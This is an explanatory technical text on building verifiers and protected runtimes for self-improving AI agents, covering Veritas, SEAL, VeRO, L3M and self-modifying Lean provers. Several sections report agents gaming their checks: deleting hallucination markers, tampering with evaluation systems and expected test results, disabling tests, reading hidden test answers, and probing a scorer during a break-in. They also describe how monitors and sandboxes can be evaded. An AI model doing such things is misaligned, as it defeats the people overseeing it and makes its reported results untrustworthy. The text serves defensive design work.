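Lu proves when repetition works. Suppose a verifier uses random numbers, and for every possible candidate each check has at most a one-in-three chance of giving the wrong verdict. Take an odd number $N$ of independent checks of the same candidate and follow the majority. The probability of a wrong verdict is then at most

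$$e^{-N/18},$$

so 125 checks bring it below one in a thousand. The theorem covers repeated checks of one candidate. Drawing many different candidates and checking each once is search, which multiplies the opportunities for error.

Both conditions are easy to break. If a property test never generates inputs with repeated values, every run will wrongly pass a routine that loses them, so a majority vote will be wrong too. Lu points out that calls to the same model are not independent, because they share its misunderstandings.

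A model judge used by MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, shows the difference between random and systematic errors. *Veritas* reports that the judge changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when it scored identical input twice. Averaging many calls could settle those cases. The judge was also supposed to accept numbers within 5% of the correct value, but on 100 tasks it rejected values that were 4% off. If it makes this error consistently, averaging more calls won't correct it.

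The Qwen team's results also suggest that new information helped at least as much as extra votes, though the differences are small. Going from three votes to five raised the combined precision and recall score for matching tests from 75.0 to 78.4, but slightly lowered the score for clear instructions. Keeping three votes but supplying examples and the correct patch raised the score for matching tests to 81.2.

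Separate authors do not guarantee independence either. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers separately write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, then ran them on a million test inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Two programmers, or two models, can make mistakes on the same difficult part of a problem.

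The engineer can measure this overlap by giving both verifiers the same wrong candidates. Suppose each accepts 10 out of 500. If their errors were independent, she would expect at most one candidate to get past both. If 5 do, the pair has a false acceptance rate of 1%, and the second verifier has only halved the errors. For sorting, it would be better to pair a property test with a check that relies on different evidence, such as a proof.

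### Verifiers that models write

Most tasks from everyday use come without a verifier, and writing one by hand is slow. In *Veritas*, a coding agent writes the verifier. The agent sees the task and its starting files, but no solution, official tests or candidate attempts. It also receives a list of the evidence the verifier will have, a library of rules for certain fields and nine principles for writing checks. One principle is that a candidate that only claims success must fail.

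The paper compares the resulting verdicts with official ones, on candidates built by the procedure described earlier. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of candidates on which the verdicts match, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would match by chance. Correcting for chance matters because a verifier that rejects everything is right 90% of the time when 90% of candidates are wrong, but its kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

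*Veritas* scored 0.79 on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, counting missing verdicts as mistakes. It scored 0.55 and 0.47 on two benchmarks not used in its design. The best of seven ordinary agent set-ups with the same model scored 0.03 to 0.08 lower. That lead is suggestive at best, since two runs of the same set-up differed by 0.083.

On Terminal-Bench, the verifiers from *Veritas* were more likely to reject a correct solution than to accept a wrong one. They accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, but rejected 97% of the candidates that did nothing and 89% of the damaged ones. If one candidate in ten were right, and the verifiers accepted 45% of right candidates and 11% of wrong ones, only 31% of accepted candidates would be right. The official verifiers in the study more often made the opposite mistake. On DeepSWE, a set of long software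 tasks, 36 of 106 official verifiers gave full marks to the correct patch with a piece missing.

A generated verifier can do better by testing code on inputs with known answers. One task was to write a function that locates damage on a metal plate from ultrasonic signals, and the starting file always returned the centre of the plate. An ordinary agent wrote a verifier that checked only the form of the answer, so the starting file passed. The verifier from *Veritas* simulated damage at three known points and required the function to find them, so the starting file failed. This method is useful whenever it is easier to create an input with a known answer than to find the answer to a given input.

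The developers also ran an improvement loop on *Veritas* itself, with agreement on validation tasks as the score. The loop kept four of 32 proposed edits. Two added general principles, to make each check as loose as the task allows and to confirm that the verifier loads. The other two changed how the system delivers verifiers for particular benchmarks. Both general principles came from the first 11 rounds, when edits didn't have to pass a significance test. In the last seven rounds, an edit needed a statistically significant gain and a confirming run, and none passed. The main comparisons don't show whether better agreement with official verdicts leads to better improvement loops, which the paper leaves for future work.

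*VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) uses generated verifiers inside a self-improvement loop. Its agents carry out tasks such as reorganising folders, where the final state of the files shows whether the work is right. A model first writes examples of correct and incorrect final states, then writes a verifier that tells them apart. The system freezes this verifier and uses it to improve the agent's prompts and procedures. The benchmark's own verifier is kept out of the search and used only to measure the results.

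The generated verifiers agreed with the official one on all 141 examples that Claude wrote, but this is weak evidence because Claude also wrote the verifiers. They agreed on 113 of the 122 final states that agents later produced. They accepted 3 of the 75 wrong states (a false acceptance rate of 4%) and rejected 6 of the 47 right ones (a false rejection rate of 13%). With so few cases, the actual false acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 11%. These states also aren't a random sample, because the system saved only the state that the verifier rated highest in each round.

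Search guided by these verifiers raised the number of tasks solved, out of 30, from 6 to 18 for GLM-5.2, the weaker agent, and from 27 to 30 for Claude. Some of that gain may come from repeated attempts, since there was no comparison with ordinary retries on the same budget. The verifiers accepted 21 of GLM-5.2's final results, of which 18 were correct, and all 30 of Claude's, which were all correct. As the formula predicts, an accepted result was more likely to be correct when it came from the stronger agent.

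Li, Yuksel and colleagues repaired the three faulty verifiers by comparing GLM-5.2's wrong result with a correct one from Claude. In one task, the verifier had checked only 5 of the 8 empty folders that needed a placeholder file, and the comparison revealed the other three. But the researchers used the official verifier to identify the wrong results, and an engineer with a new task won't have one. As a substitute, they considered flagging any accepted result that differs from the stronger agent's. This would have caught all three errors but also flagged 10 of the 18 correct results. That is too imprecise to repair a verifier automatically, but a person could have found every error by reviewing 13 results instead of 21.

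## Keeping the verifier out of the agent's reach

The engineer measured error rates for one verifier. If the agent can edit that verifier, or the file that stores its verdicts, those rates no longer apply to the loop she is running. The agent can make such edits without intending to deceive her, because the loop keeps whatever edits raise the score, and weakening a test is often easier than writing a faster sorting routine.

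According to tianpan.co's *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* (2026), the Darwin Gödel Machine learned to delete the markers meant to expose its hallucinations while its benchmark score was rising. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation's scorer worked.

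### What the agent must not control

Six parts of the engineer's system can change the verdict on a sorting routine or what happens after it.

| Part | What could go wrong if the agent controlled it | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier's code and settings | A weaker check passes wrong routines | Files the agent cannot write, restored from a clean copy before each run |
| The specification | Without the SameItems condition, an empty list counts as sorted | A fixed text, with a fingerprint stored alongside each verdict |
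| The hidden inputs | A routine stores the expected outputs and sorts nothing | Storage the agent cannot read |
| The tools that build and run the candidate | A changed library or timer gives a false result | A fresh environment with fixed versions |
| The record of verdicts | A failure turns into a pass | A log that only the trusted runtime can write |
| The acceptance gate | A candidate installs itself | A separate process that reads the log and ignores the agent |

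The trusted runtime is the part of the system that runs the verifier and records its verdicts, and the agent cannot edit it. Preventing changes is enough for most of the six parts, but the hidden inputs also have to stay secret.

The usual way to protect the verifier's files is to run the agent under an account that cannot write to them. The candidate code needs the same restriction, because the agent wrote it. If the property test loads the sorting routine into its own process, the routine runs with the test's permissions and can reach the test's data. It is safer to start the routine in a separate process without network access, send it a list and read the list it returns.

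The agent may also have changed something outside the routine, such as a library, a compiler setting or one of the tests, perhaps for good reasons. The runtime can exclude these changes by copying only the routine's source file into a fresh copy of the project and building it there. The build needs a sandbox too. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) points out that build scripts and compiler plugins can run code during the build.

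Agents usually finish with a report, in which they may well claim that every test passed. The runtime should ignore this claim and run the verifier again on the finished candidate. The extra run takes only seconds for a fast property test, but it could take hours for a SAT solver.

A verdict also has to identify what it applies to. Otherwise, the agent could tidy up the routine after it passes, and the acceptance gate could install the new version based on the old verdict. The runtime can prevent this by storing hashes with each verdict. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes, and in practice any edit changes it. The record needs hashes of the candidate, the specification, and the verifier with its settings, and the gate should refuse any candidate whose hash doesn't match the recorded one.

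An agent writing a formal proof must not be able to change the theorem statement, because a valid proof of an easier theorem doesn't prove the original one. Lean's *lean eval*, a public benchmark of theorems, gives each solver a workspace that keeps solution files separate from trusted ones. A program called comparator then checks submissions to the *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* against the fixed statement.

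Hashes alone can't stop an agent from reusing a withdrawn approval. Suppose the engineer withdraws her approval of version 12 after finding a fault in the verifier. If the agent later restores version 12, the old verdict still matches its hash. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) therefore treats every restored version as new and requires a new decision. Its gate and the gate's records are outside all the agents. A candidate's own report can serve as evidence but cannot authorize its promotion, and approvals from reviewers that the candidate controls don't count, whatever names the reviewers use.

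Zhu and Wang's protocol also divides an agent's remaining verifier calls among its copies. If a version with 100 calls left split into two and each copy inherited the full allowance, the pair could make 200 calls, and every extra call is another chance of a false acceptance. Zhu and Wang tested the protocol's decisions on several cases, including a change to the Darwin Gödel Machine's editing tool. The guarantees hold only if every protected action goes through the protocol, which is hard to ensure for an agent with a general-purpose shell.

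The runtime should also log every change to the verifier, the specification and the gate. If the engineer discovers that last Tuesday's verifier missed repeated numbers, she can look up which accepted versions depended on it. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds this record into the gate, which issues an auditable certificate for each change it admits. The design also keeps the underlying model frozen and limits self-modification to a small adapter and a versioned scaffold.

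### A proof agent that rewrites itself

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) applies most of these protections to an agent that proves theorems in Lean. The agent can rewrite everything in its workspace, which holds its prompts, tools, procedure for writing proofs and the code that proposes further changes. A fixed runtime outside the workspace runs Lean, scores the agents and manages the tasks.

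The first version, or seed, was deliberately simple. It asked a DeepSeek model for one proof, checked it once and stopped. In each of 15 generations, the same model edited the workspaces of earlier agents to produce up to three new ones. The system chose parents with high scores but discounted those that already had many children. Before a new agent could be evaluated, it had to pass a basic test that its code ran, which earned it no credit for any theorem.

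For every task, the agent returns a proof, a claim about whether it succeeded, and a record of the lemmas and subgoals it used. The runtime has six protections against false claims:

- It ignores the agent's claim of success. It puts the original statement together with the returned proof and checks them in a trusted copy of Lean.
- It rejects proofs that contain top-level Lean commands, which could otherwise let the agent substitute a different theorem.
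- It marks a lemma or subgoal as solved only after Lean has verified the evidence for it.
- It guards its own files and the verifier's settings, reverts or rejects any change it detects, and records the attempt.
- It runs the agent's code in separate worker processes on a copy of the workspace, and never loads that code into its own process.
- It rejects the placeholders "sorry" and "admit", which Lean allows in unfinished proofs.

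The agent can still use Lean as often as its time limit allows while it works on a proof. The protections apply to the final check, which the runtime performs itself.

The list omits at least one notable command, native_decide, which several successful later agents tried early on. It settles a statement by compiling and running a program, and Lean accepts the program's answer without checking each step in its kernel. The proofs are probably fine, but a pass then depends on Lean's compiler as well as its much smaller kernel. A stricter runtime could accept only axioms on a fixed list, as the grader for the Vero benchmark does. Li, Wu and colleagues argue for their protections from the design and don't report testing them against deliberate attacks, so the paper doesn't show how well they would withstand one.

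Isolation also blocked some honest work. One agent built an index of Lean's library to help it break proofs into parts, but the index needed to start another program, which the runtime forbids. The agent crashed on nearly every task and scored no better than the seed. Its descendant removed the index and did even worse, solving 13.2% of the tasks.

#### Where the tasks came from

Lean determines whether a proof is correct, but the system still needed a benchmark to supply the theorems and measure improvement. The benchmark began with 27 warm-up lemmas, 46 problems from the miniF2F collection and 3 from the Putnam university competition. The seed solved 28 of these 76 tasks.

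In the main experiment, the tasks became harder as the agents improved. If the best agent of a generation solved more than 30% of the tasks, the runtime retired up to six tasks that every agent in that generation had solved. It replaced each retired task with one from the next level if the best agent had solved at least 70% of the current level, and otherwise with a new task from the same level. The best agent's results triggered these updates, but the rules stayed fixed.

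Raw scores on different sets of tasks are not comparable, so the runtime tested the best agent again after each update and adjusted a difficulty coefficient $c$:

$$c_{t+1} = c_t \cdot \frac{r_t}{\max(r_{t+1},\, 0.1)}.$$

Here $r_t$ is the best agent's solve rate on the old tasks and $r_{t+1}$ is its rate on the new ones. If it solves 40% of the old tasks and 32% of the new ones, $c$ rises by a quarter. Multiplying every agent's raw score by the current $c$ puts all generations on one scale. Over the run, $c$ rose from 1.00 to 3.17.

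This scale depends on one agent's second test. If that agent happens to do badly on it, $c$ rises too far and all later agents look better than they are. The errors also carry over from one update to the next. Li, Wu and colleagues therefore compared agents on 244 miniF2F problems that were not used in the search.

| Agent | Share of the 244 problems solved |
|---|---|
| Seed | 12.7% |
| Best agent with changing tasks | 45.1% |
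| Best agent with fixed tasks | 32.0% |
| Second agent tested with fixed tasks | 26.6% |

The rise from 12.7% to 45.1% is large, and false claims of success are unlikely to have produced it. The advantage of changing tasks is less certain because Li, Wu and colleagues ran each condition only once. Another run with fixed tasks might have found a much better or much worse agent.

The comparison was also uneven, because the 45.1% is the best result among nine agents tested on the 244 problems, while the 32.0% is the best of only two. If all the agents were equally good, taking the best of nine results instead of the best of two would add about three points by chance. Most of the 13-point gap would remain, so the changing tasks may well have helped. Li, Wu and colleagues suggest that with fixed tasks, later agents mostly refined their solutions to problems they could already solve.

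Progress was uneven. One agent from generation 2 already solved 38.9% of the held-out problems, and one from generation 13 solved 40.6%. An agent from generation 9 reportedly solved 11.9%, or 29 problems, slightly fewer than the seed, but this figure is best treated as unconfirmed because the same agent had the top score in its generation on the active tasks.

The successful agents improved in fairly simple ways. They wrote a whole proof, ran Lean, used the error messages to repair it, and tried again a limited number of times. They also built tools to check that the lemmas they cited existed. Agents often considered proving small lemmas first and combining them into a theorem, but these attempts usually failed when the agents tried to combine the lemmas. The score rewarded only finished theorems, so it gave little basis for keeping a promising plan that didn't yet work. Goedel-Architect,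 a proof agent with a human-designed workflow, reaches 99.2% on the same test with a different model, so self-modifying agents are still far behind on this test.

### How often agents take shortcuts

In software tasks, the verifier is usually a set of tests in a repository full of other useful information. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team measured how an early version of its Qwen-Turbo model behaved in such an environment. An automated review of the model's actions flagged seven kinds of suspect behaviour on the training tasks. About 60% of all attempts passed the tests.

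| Behaviour | Share of all attempts | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Shaping the patch to suit the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the evaluation system | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
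| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

These rates depend on an automated reviewer's judgments, and some of the behaviour may be innocent, since a programmer might reasonably read a project's history to understand a bug. But about one attempt in twelve involved tampering with the evaluation system, which is hard to excuse.

The Qwen team had already removed later commits from the repositories and switched off network access for tasks that didn't need it. Attempts that involved tampering passed less often than average, which the team takes as a sign that these measures reduced the reward for tampering. The lower rate could also mean that the model tampers mostly when it is stuck on a difficult task. Attempts that found an existing solution still passed 12 points more often than average, so the measures did not remove that advantage.

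The team built the monitor to remove that advantage. During training, it recorded the commands, network connections and files involved in each attempt, compared them with a list of known shortcuts, and reduced the reward when it found a match. After each stage of training, a model-based reviewer searched new attempts for shortcuts missing from the list.

| Average over three benchmarks | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
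|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a suspect shortcut | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed with a suspect shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without one | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate, the sum of the two rows above it, fell by almost eight points. An acceptance gate based only on test results would have selected the model trained without the monitor, even though that model solved far fewer problems without a suspect shortcut.

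Suspect passes fell sharply, but the monitor that penalised shortcuts during training also counted them afterwards, so a model that had learned a shortcut missing from the monitor's list would appear clean. The paper's introduction also credits the model-based judge that filtered out badly specified tasks, but the detailed results compare training with and without the monitor, so the judge's share of the improvement is unclear. An independent review of a sample of the "clean" passes would give a better estimate of how many shortcuts remained.

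### Spotify, VeRO and L3M

*Background Coding Agents* describes how Spotify uses coding agents to make changes across thousands of software components without direct supervision. The agent has a single tool for checking its work, and the tool hides how the checks are done. The system chooses verifiers to suit the component. For example, if it finds the configuration file for Maven, a Java build tool, it runs the Maven verifier. The verifiers check the formatting, build the code and run its tests, and the agent gets back a short message with the relevant errors.

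The agent can call this tool at any time, but all the relevant verifiers run again before the system opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change. If any verifier fails, the system doesn't open the pull request. The agent works in a container with few programs and almost no access to other systems. Separate infrastructure handles tasks such as pushing code.

Tests remain a weak point because they are usually in the codebase the agent edits. Some of Spotify's agents disabled unreliable tests or rewrote code they hadn't been asked to touch. In response, Spotify added a model-based judge that compares the change with the original request. The judge rejects about a quarter of sessions, and the agent corrects course in half of those. Spotify says it hasn't yet evaluated the judge, so the number of unnecessary rejections is unknown.

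*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Scale AI for agents that improve other agents. It is unrelated to the Lean benchmark of almost the same name. The system saves every edit as a version in Git, which tracks changes to files. To test a version, the improving agent sends the version's identifier to an evaluator, which fetches that exact version, runs it with fixed dependencies, stores the results and subtracts one from the remaining budget. File permissions prevent the agent from changing the evaluation code or reading the test questions.

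Ursekar and colleagues also tried replacing these controls with written instructions. They gave Claude Code full shell access and asked it to improve an agent that answered science questions. The instructions allowed Claude Code eight evaluations on the training questions and banned it from looking at individual test questions. GPT-5.4 then reviewed the run's 258 messages and flagged ten violations.

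Four of the flags concerned test questions that the agent had printed with their answers, in one case while checking how the dataset was organised. The other six all concerned the same overrun, in which the agent counted nine training evaluations, then reasoned that they fitted the budget of eight if a repeated version didn't count. None of the flags were for changing the evaluation code.

This was a single run, with fewer separate incidents than the ten flags suggest. The instructions were inconsistent: one part limited the agent to training and validation questions, while another required it to measure a baseline on the test questions. Even so, printing individual answers clearly broke the rules. The episode looks more like carelessness than a plan to cheat, but file permissions prevent it in either case.

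L3M, from Amazon, is the most ambitious of the three because its agents can write new tools. Before a tool can read a file, contact a website or change a repository, it needs a capability token, a value that only trusted code can create and that specifies what the tool may reach. The agent's permissions determine which tokens exist. A new tool can use only the tokens that the agent who wrote it already has, so an agent can't gain permissions by writing tools. The agent also cannot write to the record of its permissions or the log of its actions.

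When a person approves a build script, L3M also stores a hash of the script, the files it includes and any other scripts it calls, and an edit to any of them cancels the approval. Eisenach and colleagues also suggest splitting the work between two agents. One writes and builds the program but cannot run it, while the other receives the finished program by its hash and can run it but not change it. For the sorting routine, the second agent could run the property test on exactly the program the first one built.

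The system is written in Lean, and Eisenach and colleagues have proved properties of many individual checks, for example that a new agent never starts with wider permissions than its parent. They argue, but do not prove, that the checks together confine a malicious program. The argument assumes that the Lean compiler, the Linux kernel and several other programs work correctly, and it doesn't cover an agent with an unrestricted shell. L3M doesn't establish that a patch is correct, so the engineer still has to supply the verifier.

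| Design | What the agent can change | What protects the verdict | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | A software component, including its tests | The system runs the verifiers again before proposing the change | A judge of unknown accuracy has to notice weakened tests |
| VeRO | The permitted files of another agent | A separate evaluator fetches and runs an exact version | The agent may know public test answers already |
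| L3M | Its own branches and tools | Tokens limit every action, and hashes fix what a person approved | It provides no check of correctness |

A simple version of Spotify's design would probably be enough for the sorting routine, provided the runtime restores its own copy of the tests before the final check. An engineer improving a scaffold needs something closer to VeRO, because she has to protect test questions and limit the number of evaluations. L3M's extra mechanisms make most sense for agents that run for days and write their own tools, because she can't list all their actions in advance.

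### What isolation cannot fix

Isolation doesn't improve a weak test. If the property test never generates repeated numbers, a secure log can still record a wrong verdict. Running the verifier in a separate process also doesn't remove mistakes it shares with the agent.

The agent may also know the hidden answers before it starts. Ursekar and colleagues warn that an agent could hard-code answers from public copies of a benchmark, and VeRO doesn't yet guard against this. File permissions don't help if the model learned the answers in training. For sorting, the engineer can avoid the problem by generating new lists after the candidate is final. A benchmark of real software repairs is much harder to refresh, because somebody has to find new bugs and check new tests.

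Even well-protected inputs gradually become less secret, because each pass or failure reveals a little about them to the agent, and an error message reveals more. The engineer therefore also has to decide how much feedback to return.

The runtime can have faults, and it is only as secure as the permissions people give it. Leaving planning, code generation and summaries to the agent keeps the runtime small and easier to inspect. Even then, if the engineer stores the hidden lists in a folder the agent can read, hashing the verifier and logging every verdict will not keep the lists secret.

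## Accepting a change and limiting what the agent learns from the verdict

Once the trusted runtime has a verdict on a new sorting routine, the engineer needs a rule for deciding whether the routine replaces the current one, and a limit on how much of the result the agent sees. The riskiest arrangement is to let the agent write its own tests and keep any routine that passes them.

### Agents that write their own tests

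*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) found that several strong models often wrote tests while repairing software from SWE-bench Verified. According to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a review that covers this work, agents wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on those they solved. Asking for more or fewer tests did not significantly change the results. Many of the tests only printed values for the agent to read, without stating what the values should be.

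An agent's tests record what the agent believes the program should do, which is probably a bigger problem than careless writing. If the agent thinks sorting should remove repeats, its test will fail any list that keeps them, and may steer the agent away from a correct repair. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) classed 14.63% of the assertions in agents' tests as weak, for example because they checked only that a value exists. That share was higher than in human-written tests, but by less than the researchers had expected.

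Tests like these can still help an agent find its own bugs. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (July 2026), Guo, Cao and colleagues studied what happens when such tests are also the only check on the agent's changes. Their agents wrote programs that play Atari games. Each run started with a weak program and a few tests and lasted ten rounds. In each round, a language model read the code, the test results and any earlier feedback, then rewrote both the program and the tests.

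The researchers separately measured how well each program played. They ran six full games for each of five random seeds and changed the games slightly, for example by sometimes repeating the previous action. The agents never saw these results.

Seven models each worked on five games. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests, but 15 played worse than random button presses. GPT-5.5's Seaquest program scored a perfect 1.00 on its tests but 0 points in the game, compared with 68.4 for random play. Six of the 15 were Pong programs that scored the minimum of −21, only slightly below the random-play average of −20.7. Most of the other nine scored well below random play.

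Some agents never found a useful strategy, while others found one and then overwrote it. In one run, DeepSeek's Breakout program reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its tests passed nearly every time.

Guo and colleagues tried allowing only edits that made the tests stricter and, separately, requiring the program to beat a trivial baseline. On Breakout, each restriction lowered the average final score of four of the six models tested. The first restriction does not prevent an agent from testing the wrong situations.

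### A limit on what self-written tests can decide

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any acceptance rule that uses only evidence the agent can see. Let $\alpha$ be the share of harmless changes that the rule rejects, and $\beta$ the share of harmful changes that it accepts. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the probability distributions of the evidence for harmless and harmful changes. Then

$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-),$$

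where $\mathrm{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.

The proof uses the set of evidence for which the rule accepts a change. Harmless changes produce evidence in this set with probability $1-\alpha$ and harmful ones with probability $\beta$. The difference, $1-\alpha-\beta$, cannot exceed $\mathrm{TV}$, and rearranging gives the bound.

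Suppose the agent's tests pass 98% of harmless changes and 95% of harmful ones, and the acceptance rule uses only whether they passed. The distance between the two pass rates is 0.03, so the rates of rejecting harmless changes and accepting harmful ones must add up to at least 97%. A rule that accepts every passing change rejects 2% of harmless changes and accepts 95% of harmful ones, which is already the lowest possible total. If a self-written test instead passes 98% of harmless changes and only 5% of harmful ones, the bound allows both error rates to be small.

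### SEAL's acceptance rule

To provide better evidence, Guo and colleagues built SEAL, the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop. It adds a hidden audit, in which the runtime plays each program through a fixed set of game situations and averages the scores. The agent cannot write the audit or see its contents. It can still write tests for its own use. After each proposal, the runtime takes these steps:

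1. It checks that the candidate runs at all.
2. It audits the incumbent, which scores $b$, and the candidate, which scores $c$.
3. It calculates an allowance for chance variation, $\delta = \max(\delta_{\min}, \rho|b|)$, where $\delta_{\min}$ and $\rho$ are fixed in advance.
4. It accepts the candidate if $c \ge b - \delta$. Otherwise it restores both the program and the tests of the incumbent.
5. It tells the agent only "accept" or "reject".

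If the incumbent scores 14, $\rho$ is 10% and $\delta_{\min}$ is 0.5, a candidate needs to score at least 12.6. Restoring the old tests also matters, because a rejected round could otherwise leave easier tests behind.

The allowance lets a program get gradually worse. Each accepted candidate becomes the next incumbent, so ten consecutive losses of 10% would all pass and leave about 35% of the original score. The engineer can prevent this by also comparing each candidate with the best version so far. For the sorting routine, she should apply the allowance to timing but not to correctness.

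On Breakout, SEAL had a higher average final score than the unprotected loop for all six models. In twelve comparisons on three other games, it scored higher in nine, tied in two and scored lower in one. But SEAL both uses a hidden audit and rolls back bad changes, and either could explain the gain. One comparison group used the same kind of rollback but relied on the agent's own tests to decide whether to keep a change. Guo and colleagues ran it in two Breakout experiments, and the averages below are for the four models that appear in both.

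| Experiment | No protection | Self-written tests with rollback | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three seeds, numbers of proposals not matched | 7.5 | 10.1 | 18.3 |
| Equal numbers of proposals | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |

With equal numbers of proposals, self-written tests with rollback produced 6.2 of the 7.7 points that SEAL gained, so most of the gain came without the hidden audit. In the other experiment, they produced only about a quarter of SEAL's gain. The comparison with equal proposals is fairer, though Guo and colleagues call it a pilot and report no spread between runs. GPT-5.5 with self-written tests and rollback scored 7.2 in one experiment and 19.9 in the other, which shows how uncertain these averages are. Rollback clearly helps, and the audit probably adds something, but how much the audit adds is unknown.

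In an extended DeepSeek run, SEAL also accepted a harmful change, which raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while the true score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates. This prevented further damage, but the program never regained its earlier true score.

SEAL's audit is a small hidden benchmark, because it averages a program's results over a fixed set of cases. The study supports hiding the deciding test from the agent, but it doesn't show that a loop can work without a score. It also covers only Atari games, with at most three seeds in the main experiment, so its figures may not carry over to software repair.

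### Telling an improvement from luck

An audit score varies by chance, so the engineer needs to know how often her acceptance rule will accept a useless edit. The simplest rule keeps any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. *Masked Erosion* (2026) calculates how often this rule accepts a scaffold edit that has no effect. If the two versions tie with probability $\pi$, the rule accepts the edit with probability $(1-\pi)/2$, which is close to one half when ties are rare. A stricter rule splits the tasks into two halves and requires that the score falls on neither half and rises on at least one. It can still accept a useless edit up to a third of the time.

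A paired test makes better use of the evidence by running both versions on the same tasks and looking only at those where one succeeds and the other fails. Suppose the candidate solves 12 tasks that the incumbent fails, and fails 8 that the incumbent solves. If the versions were equally good, the candidate would come out ahead on 12 or more of these 20 tasks 25% of the time, so this result is weak evidence of improvement. It would come out ahead on 15 or more only about 2% of the time.

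*PACE* (2026) describes a form of this test that lets the engineer check the result after every task and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Doing that with an ordinary test would raise the error rate, because each check is another chance for a false acceptance. *PACE* limits the error rate for each candidate separately, so at a 5% limit, 100 useless candidates could still produce five false acceptances on average.

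Many loops use looser rules. In the early rounds of its improvement loop, *Veritas* accepted an edit if average agreement with the official verdicts rose, no benchmark got worse and the regression checks passed. An automatic filter also rejected edits that named a task, a benchmark or a subject area, or used vocabulary from a reference solution. This filter makes it harder for an agent to store answers in its own instructions, and the engineer could copy it with little work.

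### How much of the result to return

Existing systems differ in how much they reveal to the agent. Some return only success or failure. According to *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?*, others publish scoring tables or numerical thresholds, and at least one gives the agent the verifier's source code.

A one-bit verdict on each attempt reveals little about a hidden test, but it also gives the agent little help with debugging. A counterexample is far more useful. In Lu's circuit experiment, saved counterexamples cut the average number of verifier calls from 1,094 to about 10.

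Evidence from larger programs is more limited. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) gave a coding agent four rounds to fix each of 55 real software issues. It compared three conditions for the later rounds: giving the agent no information about its previous attempt, giving it only its previous patch, and giving it that patch with a list of the tests that still failed. The type of feedback had no detectable effect, but the paper says the experiment was too small to rule one out. *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (2026) proposes measuring how efficiently agents use counterexamples on short formal tasks. Its verifier uses a finite set of tests, so a pass does not prove the answer correct.

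Guo and colleagues tested the opposite risk by running SEAL and showing the agent the audit scores after a rejection. Final scores were lower for five of six models and equal for the sixth. The largest drop was from 35.1 to 12.7, but that model's three SEAL runs varied widely, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, made a similar comparison with agents that train machine-learning models. Some agents saw a numerical score for each model they submitted, while the others learned only whether the model had beaten their previous best. On all eight datasets, the agents with one-bit feedback matched or slightly outperformed the others on data withheld from the search. Bertran and colleagues suggest that agents mostly choose between approaches that differ greatly in quality, so a yes or no is enough.

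This result may not apply to debugging, where the agent needs to know what went wrong. The engineer can meet both needs with two sets of tests. Development tests return full counterexamples, while a hidden set returns one bit, which she uses to decide whether to keep a change. If the agent overfits to the development tests, she can make more without weakening the hidden set.

### How repeated use wears out a hidden test

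Even one-bit answers gradually reveal information about a hidden test. If the agent gets $k$ answers of "accept" or "reject", there are at most $2^k$ possible sequences of answers. If the agent learns nothing else about the test, its final program depends on the test only through that sequence, so at most $2^k$ final programs are possible.

For one program chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far its average on the test is likely to be from its true average. If each case gives a score between 0 and 1, and the cases are an independent random sample of those the program will face, the probability of an error larger than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. To cover all $2^k$ possible programs, the engineer multiplies this probability by $2^k$. Setting the result equal to an acceptable risk $d$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

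$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2 + \ln(2/d)}{2n}}.$$

The measured score of the final program is within $\varepsilon$ of its true score with probability at least $1-d$. The table shows $\varepsilon$ for $d = 0.05$.

| Answers given | 200 test cases | 1,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.19 |

After ten accept-or-reject verdicts from a test with 200 cases, a score of 80% guarantees only that the true rate is above about 64%. With 1,000 cases, it guarantees about 73%. Numerical scores weaken this guarantee much faster. A score on 200 pass-or-fail cases can take 201 values, so ten scores allow $201^{10}$ sequences, and the limit on the gap between the measured and true rates rises from 16 to 38 percentage points.

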